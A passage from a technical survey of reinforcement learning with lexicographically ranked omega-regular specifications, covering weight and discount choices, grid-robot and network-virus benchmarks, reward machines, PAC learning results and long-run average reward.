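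A small error in the score for a higher-ranked specification can outweigh a real difference in a lower-ranked one. Suppose safety ranks first with weight 10 and patrolling ranks second with weight 1. The robot has two routes, neither of which is safe in the long run. The first starts with a safe stretch that leaves time for one cash-in, and then leads to a successful patrol with probability 0.5. The second is dangerous from the first step but leads to a successful patrol with probability 0.55. Both have a true safety probability of 0, so the second route should rank higher. With ζ = 0.99, however, the first route scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.60, and ranks above the second. Setting ζ to 0.999 lowers the first route's score to 0.51, which puts the second route ahead. But if the safety weight is also raised to 100, the first route scores higher again.

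A designer who raises the weights as a precaution must also move ζ closer to 1, because the proof requires the sum of the weights, multiplied by the error, to stay below p_min. For the coin bet with weights of 16.6 and 1, the error must be below about 0.0036, so if there is one early cash-in on average, ζ would have to exceed 0.996. Raising ζ makes runs longer, so the agent waits longer for the only reward it learns from.

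Hahn and colleagues reject estimating each probability separately and comparing the estimates in strict order, because any error in the top estimate, however small, would decide the comparison before the lower specifications counted. A learner that compares estimates in order therefore has to tolerate a small loss in the top specification's probability, known as slack.

### The 4×7 grid

The robot in their main example moves on a grid of 4 rows and 7 columns. In each step it chooses one of four directions. If there is enough room, it moves two cells with probability 0.5 and one cell otherwise. If there is room for only one cell it moves one, and against a wall it stays where it is. It has three specifications:

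- patrol: visit fields 1 and 2 infinitely often, or fields 3 and 4 infinitely often;
- safety: never enter a dangerous field;
- charging: visit a charging field at least once.

With the specifications ranked in this order, the robot can patrol with certainty. The safest way to do so is to go up and then right, towards fields 3 and 4. The crossing is two cells wide, so the robot can get across with one double move or two single moves, but a single move followed by a double one takes it into danger. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the safety probability is 0.75. In those runs, the robot has already violated the safety specification, so it can charge without lowering the safety probability further. Charging only after an accident looks odd, but it follows from the ranking. The probabilities of patrolling, staying safe and charging are therefore 1, 0.75 and 0.25.

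If safety comes first, the robot still starts the crossing, since its first move is safe. After that move, it walks north against the wall forever, which keeps it in the same cell. It ends up patrolling with probability 0.5, is always safe and never charges.

The 2023 version also allows several specifications to share a level. The learner maximizes a weighted sum within each level and ranks the levels lexicographically. Hahn and colleagues kept patrol at the top and put safety and charging together below it, with weights of 20, 1 and 1. The robot now goes to fields 1 and 2 in the lower left corner instead. It patrols and charges with certainty but stays safe only half the time.

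Here are the three policies under different weights, which apply to patrol, safety and charging in that order:

| Policy | Patrol, safety, charging | Weights 4, 2, 1 | Weights 400, 20, 1 | Weights 20, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross to the right | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 5.75 | 415.25 | 21 |
| Go to the lower left | 1, 0.5, 1 | 6 | 411 | 21.5 |
| Cross, but stop if it becomes risky | 0.5, 1, 0 | 4 | 220 | 11 |

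To rank three specifications strictly, Hahn and colleagues use weights f², f and 1. The first policy beats the second when 0.75f + 0.25 > 0.5f + 1, or f > 3. A designer who wanted the strict ranking but chose f = 2 would get the robot that goes to the lower left, with twice the risk of entering a dangerous field. As with the patrol robot, the designer would not be able to see the mistake in the training curves.

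The experiments used f = 20 for the strict rankings on this grid, which satisfies the paper's rule if p_min is at least 1/19 (about 0.053). The table shows only that p_min is at most 0.25, because policies not listed there may lie closer together.

The ζ of 0.9 used for the patrol-first ranking is well outside the range the proof covers. The weights add up to 421, and the robot could easily claim the payoff for its safety bit once on the way to the crossing. The bound on the total error is then at least 421 × 0.1, or about 42, but the proof needs it to be below 0.25. The learner found the right policy anyway. One likely reason is that the robot gains little by claiming the safety payoff early. It would risk ending the run with a payoff of 20, while waiting until it has recorded the patrol gets it at least 400. The proof's condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary, at least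 when the top specification is certain to succeed.

### When the specifications exclude each other, and when they don't

On a smaller 4×4 grid, the robot's first priority is to visit all four numbered fields infinitely often. Its second is never to enter a dangerous field, and its third is to charge infinitely often. The grid is so cramped that the robot always risks entering a dangerous field while patrolling, and if it patrols forever, it is certain to enter one eventually. Ranking patrol first therefore gives probabilities of 1 for patrol, 0 for safety and 1 for charging, while ranking safety first swaps the patrol and safety values and leaves charging at 1.

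When patrol comes first, the ranking therefore gives no protection against danger. Every remaining policy has a safety probability of 0, so a robot that steps into danger once in a thousand rounds scores the same on safety as one that does so in every round. If the designer cares about that difference, the objective needs a numerical penalty for each visit to a dangerous field.

On a larger 5×5 grid, the same three specifications do not conflict, and the robot learns to satisfy all of them with probability 1. Hahn and colleagues set ζ to only 0.5 here, which is harmless because the robot gets the highest possible payoff only by recording all three specifications before every cash-in. Ignoring discounting, a policy achieves that payoff only if it satisfies all three with probability 1, whatever the values of ζ and the weights.

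Two of the larger models also do not test whether the weights enforce a ranking, because the learner satisfies both specifications with probability 1 in each. In one, an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) that works with a human operator must never enter a restricted zone and must eventually visit three waypoints. In the other, which appears only in the 2023 version, a spotlight must eventually reach the border of a grid and stay there forever, and it must hit a randomly moving object infinitely often. These results do show that the method can find a good policy in models with tens of thousands of states.

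### The virus model

A better test is a model of a virus that spreads through a computer network, with the learner as the attacker. An attack gets past a node's firewall with probability 0.5 and then infects the node with probability 0.5. The first objective is to infect node (3, 2) eventually and, if node (3, 1) is still uninfected at that point, to infect that node within two steps. The second is to infect node (1, 1) without ever infecting nodes (2, 2) and (2, 3), which form a barrier.

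If the first objective ranks higher, the attacker crosses the barrier so that it can infect (3, 1) before (3, 2). The first objective then succeeds with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. If the second objective ranks higher, the attacker doesn't cross the barrier and reaches (1, 1) through (3, 1). The second objective then succeeds with probability 1 and the first with probability 0.25, which is also the chance that a single attack succeeds.

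The learner needed 150,000 training episodes for the first ranking and 700,000 for the second. Hahn and colleagues say the problem is particularly hard because the attacker has to discover a long sequence of actions and the two objectives interfere with each other during learning. The size of the weights is unlikely to be the difficulty, because when the first objective ranks higher, it needs a weight of only 4/3 relative to the second to choose correctly between these two policies. Hahn and colleagues used 10.

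### Size and running time

The table lists the learned results, with the probabilities in order of rank.

| Model and ranking | States | States in product | Probabilities | Episodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid: patrol, safety, charging | 16 | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 65,000 | 6.4 |
| 4×4 grid: safety, patrol, charging | 16 | 1,024 | 1, 0, 1 | 75,000 | 2.0 |
| 5×5 grid: patrol, safety, charging | 25 | 1,600 | 1, 1, 1 | 200,000 | 12.5 |
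| 4×7 grid: patrol, safety, charging | 28 | 3,584 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 100,000 | 23.2 |
| 4×7 grid: safety, patrol, charging | 28 | 3,584 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 200,000 | 10.6 |
| 4×7 grid: patrol, then the other two equally | 28 | 3,584 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 150,000 | 11.9 |
| Virus: first objective, second objective | 809 | 58,248 | 1, 0 | 150,000 | 41.4 |
| Virus: second objective, first objective | 809 | 58,248 | 1, 0.25 | 700,000 | 192.0 |
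| UAV: restricted zones, waypoints | 11,448 | 732,672 | 1, 1 | 120,000 | 93.6 |
| Spotlight: border, object | 41,472 | 497,664 | 1, 1 | 300,000 | 97.4 |
| Königsberg: seven bridges, equal weights | 19 | 5,318,784 | sum of 6 | 30,000 | 3.6 |

The product grows quickly in the Königsberg model. Each bridge needs an automaton with three states, for "not yet crossed", "crossed once" and "crossed too often", and the tracker adds one bit, making six combinations per bridge. With seven bridges and 19 environment states, the full product has 19 × 6⁷ = 5,318,784 states. Yet this was one of the fastest cases. The program composes the environment, automata and tracker as the agent moves, so it never builds the parts the agent doesn't visit. Hahn and colleagues found that running time depends more on how hard the right policy is to discover than on the number of states.

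The rankings apply to the trained policy. During training, the robot can walk into danger, and usually has to in order to learn where the danger is. Hahn and colleagues state that they do not address safe learning, which aims to avoid violations during training as well.

### Checking the learned policies

All these experiments ran in Mungojerrie, an open-source program that *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes as a tool for testing reward schemes. The program reads a finite environment written in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker. It also reads automata in a standard file format or has another program generate them from LTL formulas. It then runs Q-learning or one of two related algorithms. After training, it fixes the learned policy, which turns the environment into a Markov chain, a process with no choices left. Its built-in model checker computes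 the exact satisfaction probabilities for this chain.

Model checking the learned policy avoids having to run many tests to find rare violations. It also catches mistakes that don't show up in the learner's values. In one case from Hahn and colleagues' 2018 work on single specifications, Q-learning rated two policies as equally good, but the model checker found that the policy mixing them satisfied the specification with probability only 0.5.

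Experiments with the tool also showed that the choice of automaton can matter as much as the reward. Hahn and colleagues compared two automata for the formula FG x ∨ GF y, which requires that x holds forever from some point on or that y holds infinitely often. Both automata are correct, but one can lead the agent to commit too early to the first option after a long stretch of x. The test environment had two long chains of states. In one, the agent sees x many times before it sees only y, and in the other, the reverse. After 2,000 episodes, Q-learning with the better automaton reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1, while with the other automaton it mostly learned policies that succeed with probability 0.5.

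### Parameters that the learner does not know

The rule for the weights depends on p_min, which a model-free learner doesn't know. Computing p_min requires the transition probabilities, and it covers every positional policy, including bad ones that no designer would use. Hahn and colleagues chose f = 10 or f = 20 for their ranked examples and tuned the parameters by hand to minimize training time. They could do this because they had a complete model and could check each result. A designer with such a model could also compute the best policy directly instead of learning it. Hahn and colleagues remark that their proofs rely heavily on well-chosen parameters, but that in practice they learned correct policies reliably. The table supports this for small models where someone can verify the answer, but in a building that nobody has modelled, a designer wouldn't notice a wrong f.

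The existence of a sufficient weight also depends on the model being finite. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, a 2026 paper on planning rather than learning, ranks a robot's clearance from obstacles above the length of its path. In this continuous setting, infinitely many paths share the best clearance, and others can come arbitrarily close to it, so there is no smallest gap like p_min. The paper concludes from its experiments that no fixed set of weights reliably gives a nearly optimal lexicographic solution, and it proposes a planner that instead compares the two costs in order of priority.

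*LPPG-RL* (2025) learns a policy without hand-chosen weights by projecting each update onto directions that respect the higher-ranked objectives. But it ranks ordinary numerical rewards, so a designer would first have to translate each omega-regular specification into a reward, and the translation used here would reintroduce ζ.

Even a single specification is hard to learn without prior knowledge. Suppose the lobby robot waits in one place and has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the stairwell at each step. It has a 99 percent chance of not slipping during 10,000 steps of training, so waiting will probably look safe. But a robot that waits there forever will eventually slip, so the true probability of staying out of the stairwell is 0. Because of cases like this, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high confidence after a bounded amount of training in every environment.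 This kind of guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC).

PAC guarantees become possible if the learner is given certain information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a recurrence time, roughly the expected time until the agent has visited a set of recurring states twice. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024), which bounds the total shortfall from the best satisfaction probability during learning, takes the smallest transition probability as an input. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which concerns two-player games, uses a parameter L that bounds the expected time to reach the target. For an error of ε, considering the first 2(L + 1)/ε steps is enough, which is 1,020 steps for L = 50 and ε = 0.1.

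Another approach gives up the bound on training time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner can find optimal policies for one omega-regular specification in the limit without knowing any parameter. Its reward machine records which transitions the agent has seen. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent follows a fixed plan within what currently appears to be an accepting end component, and it updates that component when the agent sees new transitions. The learner then solves a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., each more accurately than the last. The drawback is that the reward machine is exponentially large.

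*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that guesses the missing parameter directly. The algorithm learns to reach a target state and works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and sets both the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ. It simulates the environment, builds a partial model and extracts the best policy for that model. The guess determines how much evidence the algorithm needs. For example, if every possible exit from a set of states has a probability of at least 0.01, then an action that can lead to an exit has less than a 1 percent chance of never doing so in 459 tries.

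The guess is eventually low enough, whatever the true value is. Later, the allowed error falls below the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, after which any policy within that error is optimal. The failure chances of all the stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some finite stage, then, the algorithm produces only optimal policies. Palasamudram and colleagues present this as stronger than the result of Le and colleagues, which they say shows only that the values converge. That seems unfair, since the convergence theorem of Le and colleagues also gives a finite point after which every policy is optimal. The newer work does add an implementation and a description of that point in terms of the environment.

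On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, the dining philosophers, the upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16. A user who waited for the bounds to confirm the policy would have waited much longer than necessary. The implementation makes practical adjustments to the algorithm, so these runs don't test the sample sizes the proof requires.

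Palasamudram and colleagues also give a worst-case bound on the gap between any two positional policies, which for a single reachability goal bounds p_min itself. With |S| states, |A| actions and transition probabilities whose common denominator for any action is at most D, two different values differ by at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For the 4×7 grid, with 28 states, 4 actions and D = 2, this is 2⁻⁵⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵². A weight based on this value would be useless in practice, so we still need to know p_min even if we know the grid's size and the form of its probabilities.

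Their algorithm handles one reachability goal and builds a model of the environment, and they leave a model-free version to future work. A version for ranked specifications does not seem to exist, but the same idea could plausibly be applied to f and ζ. With two specifications, stage k could use f = 2ᵏ and 1 − ζ = 1/4ᵏ. The weight would eventually exceed any bound, while the error multiplied by the weights would still shrink to zero. For the coin bet, stage 5 would be enough if there is at most one early cash-in on average, since f would be 32 and the total error at most about 0.032, half of p_min. But a run would then last 1,024 cash-ins on average, and Q-learning would have to solve each stage accurately. The designer would also have no way to know that they could stop at stage 5.

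## Specification first, discounted reward second: omega-regular reward machines

The grid robots had several ranked specifications and no task reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, by Hahn and colleagues, ranks a single specification above a discounted reward. Earlier work had ranked discounted rewards against each other, ranked specifications against each other, or combined safety with a reward. Hahn and colleagues knew of no earlier work that combined discounted reward with general omega-regular specifications in model-free learning.

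### One machine for both objectives

An omega-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton whose transitions also carry numerical rewards. It is a tuple (Σ, U, u₀, δ, ρ, F), where Σ is the set of input labels, U is the finite set of states and u₀ is the starting state. The function δ gives the possible next states for each state and label, ρ assigns a reward to each transition, and F is the set of accepting transitions. If every reward is 0, the machine is an ordinary Büchi automaton. If every transition is accepting, every infinite run satisfies the specification and the machine is an ordinary reward machine. Where δ allows several next states, the agent chooses among them, as with the good-for-MDPs automata described earlier.

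The machine for the patrol robot has five states. It advances when the robot reaches room A, then B, then C, then D. From the fifth state, it returns to the start and gives a reward of 1. Hahn and colleagues add the specification by marking this last transition as accepting, so the same event earns the reward and counts towards the endless patrol.

The specification and the reward can also express different goals. In another example, a robot has to bring mail and coffee to an office. Either order satisfies the specification, but the robot should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. The designer expresses the required deliveries with accepting transitions and the preferred order with rewards.

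With P, P* and the discounted reward J as before, the value of the lexicographic objective is

V* = sup { J(π) : P(π) = P* }.

A policy is ε-optimal if P(π) = P* and J(π) > V* − ε. The tolerance applies only to the reward, and the satisfaction probability must equal P* exactly.

### Why there may be no best policy

The definition uses a supremum because the best value may be out of reach, as with the robot that kept postponing its crossing. Hahn and colleagues prove this with an even simpler case. An agent writes an endless sequence of letters. Each a pays 1, each b pays 0, and the specification requires infinitely many b's. If the agent writes a for n steps and b from then on, it satisfies the specification with certainty and earns

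1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

As n grows, this approaches 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99. To earn exactly 100, the agent would have to write a at every step with probability 1, and then b would never occur. So no policy is best, even with unlimited memory. Writing one extra a before following any policy that earns J < 100 raises the reward to 1 + 0.99J.

An agent that eventually writes only b's must first write 459 a's to come within 1 of the supremum, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. It must write 688 to come within 0.1, and each further tenfold reduction in the gap takes about 229 more.

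A satisfaction probability of 1 is therefore compatible with any finite delay. Someone who watches the agent for 459 steps sees no b, yet this doesn't violate the objective.

An agent can also come within 1 of the supremum without the delay. If it writes b at every 70th step, from the beginning and forever, it loses 0.989 in total. Most designers would prefer this policy, but the lexicographic objective gives them no way to require it. The objective ranks it just above the policy that writes 459 a's and then only b's, which loses 0.992, but below the one that writes 460 a's before switching to b's.

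### Solving a known model in two stages

When the transition probabilities are known, the first stage computes the best satisfaction probability from every state of the product. The graph search removes every state from which the agent cannot reach an accepting transition. It then removes every action that might lead to a removed state, and every state that has no actions left. It repeats this until nothing changes, and from the states that remain, success is certain. For the other states, a linear program finds the smallest numbers p_q ≥ 0 with

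p_q ≥ Σ T(q, a)(q′) · p_q′ for every action a,

where the sum runs over the next states q′, and p is 1 wherever success is certain.

Hahn and colleagues then delete every action for which the right-hand side is smaller than p_q, because taking it would lower the chance of success. For the patrol robot, this rules out trying to repair the wire, since trying would lower the probability from 1 to 0.8. The robot in the lobby can either wait or cross, and it keeps both actions because each leaves the probability at 0.9.

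The second stage optimizes the reward over the surviving actions. Its linear program finds the smallest numbers v_q with

v_q ≥ Σ T(q, a)(q′) · (ρ(q, a, q′) + λ·v_q′) for every surviving action a.

The actions for which this holds with equality form a policy with the highest discounted reward. This policy is enough for the patrol robot, because the fastest safe patrol earns the most reward and also satisfies the specification.

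The letter example needs one more step, because deleting actions prevents irreversible mistakes but doesn't stop the agent from putting off b forever. Neither letter lowers the satisfaction probability, since the agent can still write infinitely many b's after any finite number of a's. The first stage therefore deletes nothing. The second stage compares 1 + 0.99v for a with 0.99v for b, which gives v = 100 and a policy that always writes a. This policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.

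The agent must therefore eventually switch to a policy that pursues the specification. None of the remaining actions lowers the chance of success, so the agent can switch after any number of steps and still achieve P*. If rewards lie between 0 and R, switching after n steps reduces the discounted reward by at most λⁿ·R/(1 − λ), and the designer can make this loss as small as desired by choosing a large enough n.

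Alternatively, the agent can switch with a small fixed probability at every step. It then needs no step counter, but it waits much longer. To stay within 1 of the supremum in the letter example, it must switch with probability at most about 0.0001 per step, so it waits roughly 9,800 steps on average instead of 459.

A specification that only forbids things, such as G¬stairwell, needs no switch. The agent satisfies it by avoiding mistakes, so any policy that uses only the surviving actions achieves P*. The second stage therefore gives an exact optimum.

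### Learning in two phases

A model-free learner cannot delete actions in advance, because it doesn't know which ones lower the satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues instead translate the problem into one with ordinary rewards. They make two copies of the product, one for each phase of a run, and add a final state.

Every run starts in the reward phase, where the agent collects the machine's rewards without discounting. After each step, the run stays in this phase with probability λ and otherwise moves permanently to the specification phase. There, the machine's rewards no longer count, and each accepting transition has probability 1 − ζ of ending the run with a reward of f, as in the earlier translation for a single specification.

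The random change of phase takes the place of discounting. The agent is still in the reward phase at step i with probability λⁱ⁻¹, so the expected sum of the rewards it collects is

r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …,

which is the discounted reward.

The preprint's formal definition reverses the two probabilities. Under it, the run stays in the reward phase with probability 1 − λ and leaves with probability λ. The diagram's caption gives them correctly. The version Hahn and colleagues published in 2023 at ECAI, a European conference on artificial intelligence, contains the same contradiction. Implementing the definition literally with λ = 0.99 gives a reward phase that lasts about one step and an effective discount factor of 0.01, so the supremum for the letters would be about 1.01 instead of 100.

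The current phase is part of the state, so the agent can learn a different behaviour for each phase. In the letter example, it learns to write *a* in the reward phase and *b* in the specification phase, for a total of 100 + f. With λ = 0.9, the robot in the lobby learns to wait in the reward phase and cross in the specification phase, for a total of 10 + 0.9f.

Two theorems connect these totals to the original problem, the first of which covers the specification phase. Theorem 1 states that for any payoff f there is some ε > 0 such that, if ζ is close enough to 1, the best value from a state q lies between f·P*(q) and f·P*(q) + ε, and any positional policy whose values are within ε of the best satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability. Near-optimal values are enough to guarantee this because of p_min, the smallest gap between positional policies.

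Theorem 2 covers the whole run. For any ε between 0 and 1, if f is large enough and ζ is then close enough to 1, the best value from q in the reward phase lies between

V*(q) + f·P*(q) and V*(q) + f·P*(q) + ε.

As with the ranked specifications, a larger f needs a ζ closer to 1, so the designer has to choose f before ζ. For fixed parameters, the translated problem has only numerical rewards, and Hahn and colleagues solve it with Q-learning.

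### From the trained policy to a working robot

The phase does not change at random in a real building, so the designer has to decide when the robot switches policies. Hahn and colleagues have the robot follow the reward-phase policy for k steps and then switch to the specification-phase policy. They make k large enough that all later rewards are worth less than ε. Training does not depend on ε, so the designer can choose k afterwards.

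Keeping the random switch after training would be a mistake, because it would discount rewards that the objective already discounts. If the agent in the letter example moved on with probability 0.01 after each step, its expected discounted reward would be 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.

After step k, the task reward no longer influences the robot. With λ = 0.99 and one step per second, the 459 steps take less than eight minutes, so a robot that works for a month would ignore the task reward for almost all of that time. The coffee robot would keep delivering, but nothing in the translated objective would stop it from pausing in the coffee room on every round. Q-learning's own discount factor gives the robot only a weak incentive to hurry.

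The designer can avoid this when the policy from the reward phase already satisfies the specification with probability P*. The safe patrol does, so the robot never needs to switch. If the model is known, a model checker can confirm that a policy reaches P*, as in the grid experiments.

### How large the payoff must be

The proof of Theorem 2 gives a sufficient size for f. Let d be the largest difference in discounted reward between any two policies, and let p′ be the highest satisfaction probability below P* that a positional policy can have. Apart from a factor discussed below, the condition is

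f ≥ d/(P* − p′) + 1.

This is the cruder ratio from the discussion of weights, plus 1. The published formula also multiplies the probability gap by a factor γ, which the proof doesn't define. It is probably the discount factor λ under an older name, in which case it hardly changes the result when λ = 0.99.

When rewards are not negative, d is at most the largest reward divided by 1 − λ, and this bound can be used if the model is unknown. For the patrol robot the bound is 100, so with a probability gap of 0.2 the condition requires an f of about 500. With the distances assumed earlier, a weight of 3.8 was enough to make the robot avoid the wire, and Hahn and colleagues used 10.

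That choice works for a repair that fails one time in five. With the same distances and a failure rate of one in a hundred, the necessary weight was about 160, so a learner with f = 10 would try the repair. To meet the condition, f would have to be about 10,000.

### Nine small experiments

Hahn and colleagues implemented the translation in Mungojerrie and ran Q-learning on nine models, all with λ = 0.99. The table gives the size of each product before the translation doubles it.

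| Model | Product states | f | ζ | Exploration rate | Initial Q-value | Episodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path | 6 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 3,000 | 0.56 |
| Promises | 16 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 3,000 | 0.71 |
| 4×4 grid robot | 64 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Virus | 859 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 | 150,000 | 61.28 |
| Arbitration ring | 169 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0 | 175,000 | 45.38 |
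| Two acceptable regions | 6 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 | 30,000 | 4.80 |
| Office patrol with wire | 876 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 350,000 | 165.05 |
| Office deliveries | 1,248 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 200,000 | 77.27 |
| Office deliveries with wire | 1,254 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 250,000 | 111.01 |

In the cheapest-path model, the rewards steer the agent to the lowest-cost path instead of the shortest one. In the promises model, the reward is an advance the agent receives for taking on an obligation. In the arbitration ring, the reward measures the fraction of time spent negotiating a protocol.

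The patrol robot learned the safe route after 350,000 episodes, in under three minutes. The office models require the agent to discover long sequences of actions, so Hahn and colleagues set the initial Q-values to 7 or 100 to encourage it to try untried actions. They set the learning rate between 0.002 and 0.01. Episodes in the specification phase restarted after too many steps without an accepting transition, with limits between 20 and 1,500.

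The paper doesn't explain why the patrol robot has a ζ of only 0.5, but a calculation with the distances assumed earlier suggests a reason. Q-learning used a separate discount factor of 0.999. With ζ = 0.99, a run in the specification phase lasts 100 rounds on average, or about 3,000 steps on the safe route, and discounting shrinks the payoff of 10 to about 2.5. A robot that tries the repair finishes its rounds sooner, so its payoff is worth about 2.6 even after allowing for the risk, and the robot would learn to try the repair. With ζ = 0.5, the safe route is worth 9.4 and the repair 7.7. The lower ζ is legitimate here because any ζ strictly between 0 and 1 is correct when the robot can satisfy the specification with probability 1.

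The two delivery models use ζ = 0, just outside that range. A single accepting transition then ends the run, so in general an agent could make one delivery and then get stuck without losing any payoff. The learned policies still passed the check after training.

In that check, Hahn and colleagues found that the values of each learned policy matched those from the linear programs in all nine models. This is good evidence that the translation works with suitable parameters, but weaker evidence that a designer could choose them for an unknown environment. The largest f belongs to a model with only six states, so a model's size doesn't indicate how large f should be, and the paper gives no success rates over repeated runs. The check also doesn't measure how long a policy postpones satisfying the specification, since a long delay lowers neither value.

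### Preferences, repairs and self-binding contracts

Besides the boat race, Hahn and colleagues propose three uses for these machines. The simplest is to express preferences among behaviours that all satisfy the specification. A Büchi automaton treats all accepting transitions alike, while an omega-regular reward machine can give some of them a higher reward. For example, a robot that has to recharge infinitely often could get a higher reward for using the charger by the window. But if it can move freely between chargers, the preference may last only as long as the reward phase, because nothing makes the policy for the specification phase favour either one.

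Another use is to repair the agent's observations. A repair machine lets the agent rewrite some observations before the automaton reads them, with a penalty for each change. The agent must satisfy the specification while keeping the discounted penalties low.

Postponement is a problem here. Suppose a faulty sensor never registers the office, so the robot must take a penalty of 1 to correct the record each time a visit is to count. Waiting n steps before the first correction multiplies the total discounted penalty by λⁿ. The robot can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero by waiting longer, so no policy is optimal.

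The third use is a Ulysses contract, named after the hero of the Odyssey, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the sirens safely. The agent commits to visiting certain states infinitely often, and rewards represent temptations. The contract works well when a temptation could make the voyage home impossible, because yielding to it lowers the probability of satisfying the specification. It constrains the agent much less if Ulysses can always sail home later, since he can then listen for 459 steps, or 4,590, before he leaves.

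*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of binding oneself. In its model, an action can require the agent to make a promise about its future behaviour, and the agent may receive a reward for making it. No amount of reward can make up for breaking a promise. The paper combines all the promises into one automaton and ranks keeping them above the discounted reward, so the method described here can learn a policy.

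Combining promises can produce very large automata. In a test on 10,000 random formulas, the program finished within ten minutes for 99.47 percent of them. The largest automaton had about 25 million states, but after simplification the automata had 7 states on average and at most 320.

### Limiting the delay

Their main example also shows how a designer can remove the incentive to postpone. A robot has to keep visiting a clean lab and a dirty lab, and must pay for decontamination before returning to the clean one. If these fees were the only rewards, the robot would put off its visits to avoid paying. Hahn and colleagues write that such strategies are seldom satisfactory in practice, so they reward the robot for each visit to the dirty lab that follows one to the clean lab, and make this reward larger than either of the two decontamination fees.

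The specification is still necessary because the clean lab has a shortcut guarded by a device that may disable the robot. Reward alone would favor the shortcut if the risk were low enough. With both the reward and the specification, the robot learned after 20 minutes of computation to take the safe route and keep working.

This remedy requires a reward that grows with progress on the specification. If no such reward is available, the designer can write a deadline into the formula. In *From liveness to promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009) observe that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bounded time", although LTL sets no bound. Their extension of LTL adds a "promptly" operator, which requires a single bound k to hold for all runs of a system.

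In the letters example, this would rule out switching at random with a fixed probability, since the wait would then have no upper bound. It would still allow 459 a's, or a million, because k can be any finite number. To keep the delay acceptable, the designer has to choose a specific k.

Suppose every 70 consecutive letters must include a b. This only forbids runs of 70 letters without a b, so the two-stage method gives an exact optimum, which is to repeat 69 a's and then a b forever, for a discounted reward of about 99.01. The deadline reduces the reward by less than 1 percent and makes a best policy possible. But as Kupferman and colleagues point out, designers often don't know a suitable bound in advance, and a large one can make the automaton very large. A deadline too short for the environment would also lower the achievable probability of satisfying the specification.

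*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) builds the preference for speed into the logic. In discounted LTL, "eventually reach the office" has the value λⁿ if the robot first reaches it after n steps. Events in the distant future hardly affect this value, so PAC learning is possible without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

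The drawback is that speed can now outweigh certainty. With λ = 0.99, a 90 percent chance of being in the office immediately is worth 0.9, while certain arrival after 20 steps is worth 0.82. Ranking this value above a task reward would keep the agent from violating the specification to earn more reward, but the agent could still risk a violation to finish sooner. If the operators in a formula have different discount factors, the best policy may also need infinite memory.

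All these remedies change the specification or add to the reward. Kazemi and colleagues instead use the long-run average of the reward, so an agent gains nothing by postponing the specification for any fixed number of steps.

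## Specification first, long-run average reward second

Kazemi and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, March 2026) maximize average reward among the policies that satisfy a specification with the highest possible probability. Their agent learns in a single uninterrupted run, so nobody has to return it to its starting point between attempts.

### A workbench and an inspection point

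Their smallest example has two states, only one of which is labeled a. Suppose a robot can be at a workbench or at an inspection point, and a marks the inspection point. The robot earns 1 for each step it stays at the workbench and nothing otherwise. The specification GF a requires it to visit the inspection point infinitely often.

If the robot stays at the workbench for k steps, goes to the inspection point and comes straight back, it earns a total reward of k in k + 2 steps. Repeating this forever gives an average of k/(k + 2) per step, which is 2/(k + 2) less than the robot would earn by never leaving the workbench. Keeping this loss to at most 0.01 requires k to be at least 198, and keeping it to at most 0.001 requires k to be at least 1,998.

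No fixed k gives an average of 1, and neither does any other policy with finite memory. To satisfy the specification, such a policy must spend some fraction f > 0 of its time at the inspection point in the long run, which limits its average to 1 − f. With unbounded memory, however, the robot can stay at the workbench for 1 step, then 2, then 3, and so on, with an inspection after each stay. After m inspections its average so far is

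(m + 1)/(m + 5),

which approaches 1. This policy satisfies the specification and earns as much as a robot that ignores it. A best policy therefore exists here, unlike in the discounted problem, but it has to count higher and higher.

The simpler policy may be preferable in practice. The robot with growing stays takes 79,000 steps before its average after an inspection reaches 0.99, while the average of the robot with k = 198 never drops below 0.99.

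### What "infinitely often" leaves open

The robot with growing stays satisfies GF a because it always makes another inspection, but the share of its time spent on inspections shrinks towards zero. At one step per second, it makes about 7,900 inspections in its first year, and by then more than two hours pass between them. A robot that doubles its stay each time makes only 24 in the first year, the last after 194 days and the next after 388. Both robots satisfy the specification with certainty and have a long-run average of 1, so the lexicographic objective ranks them equal.

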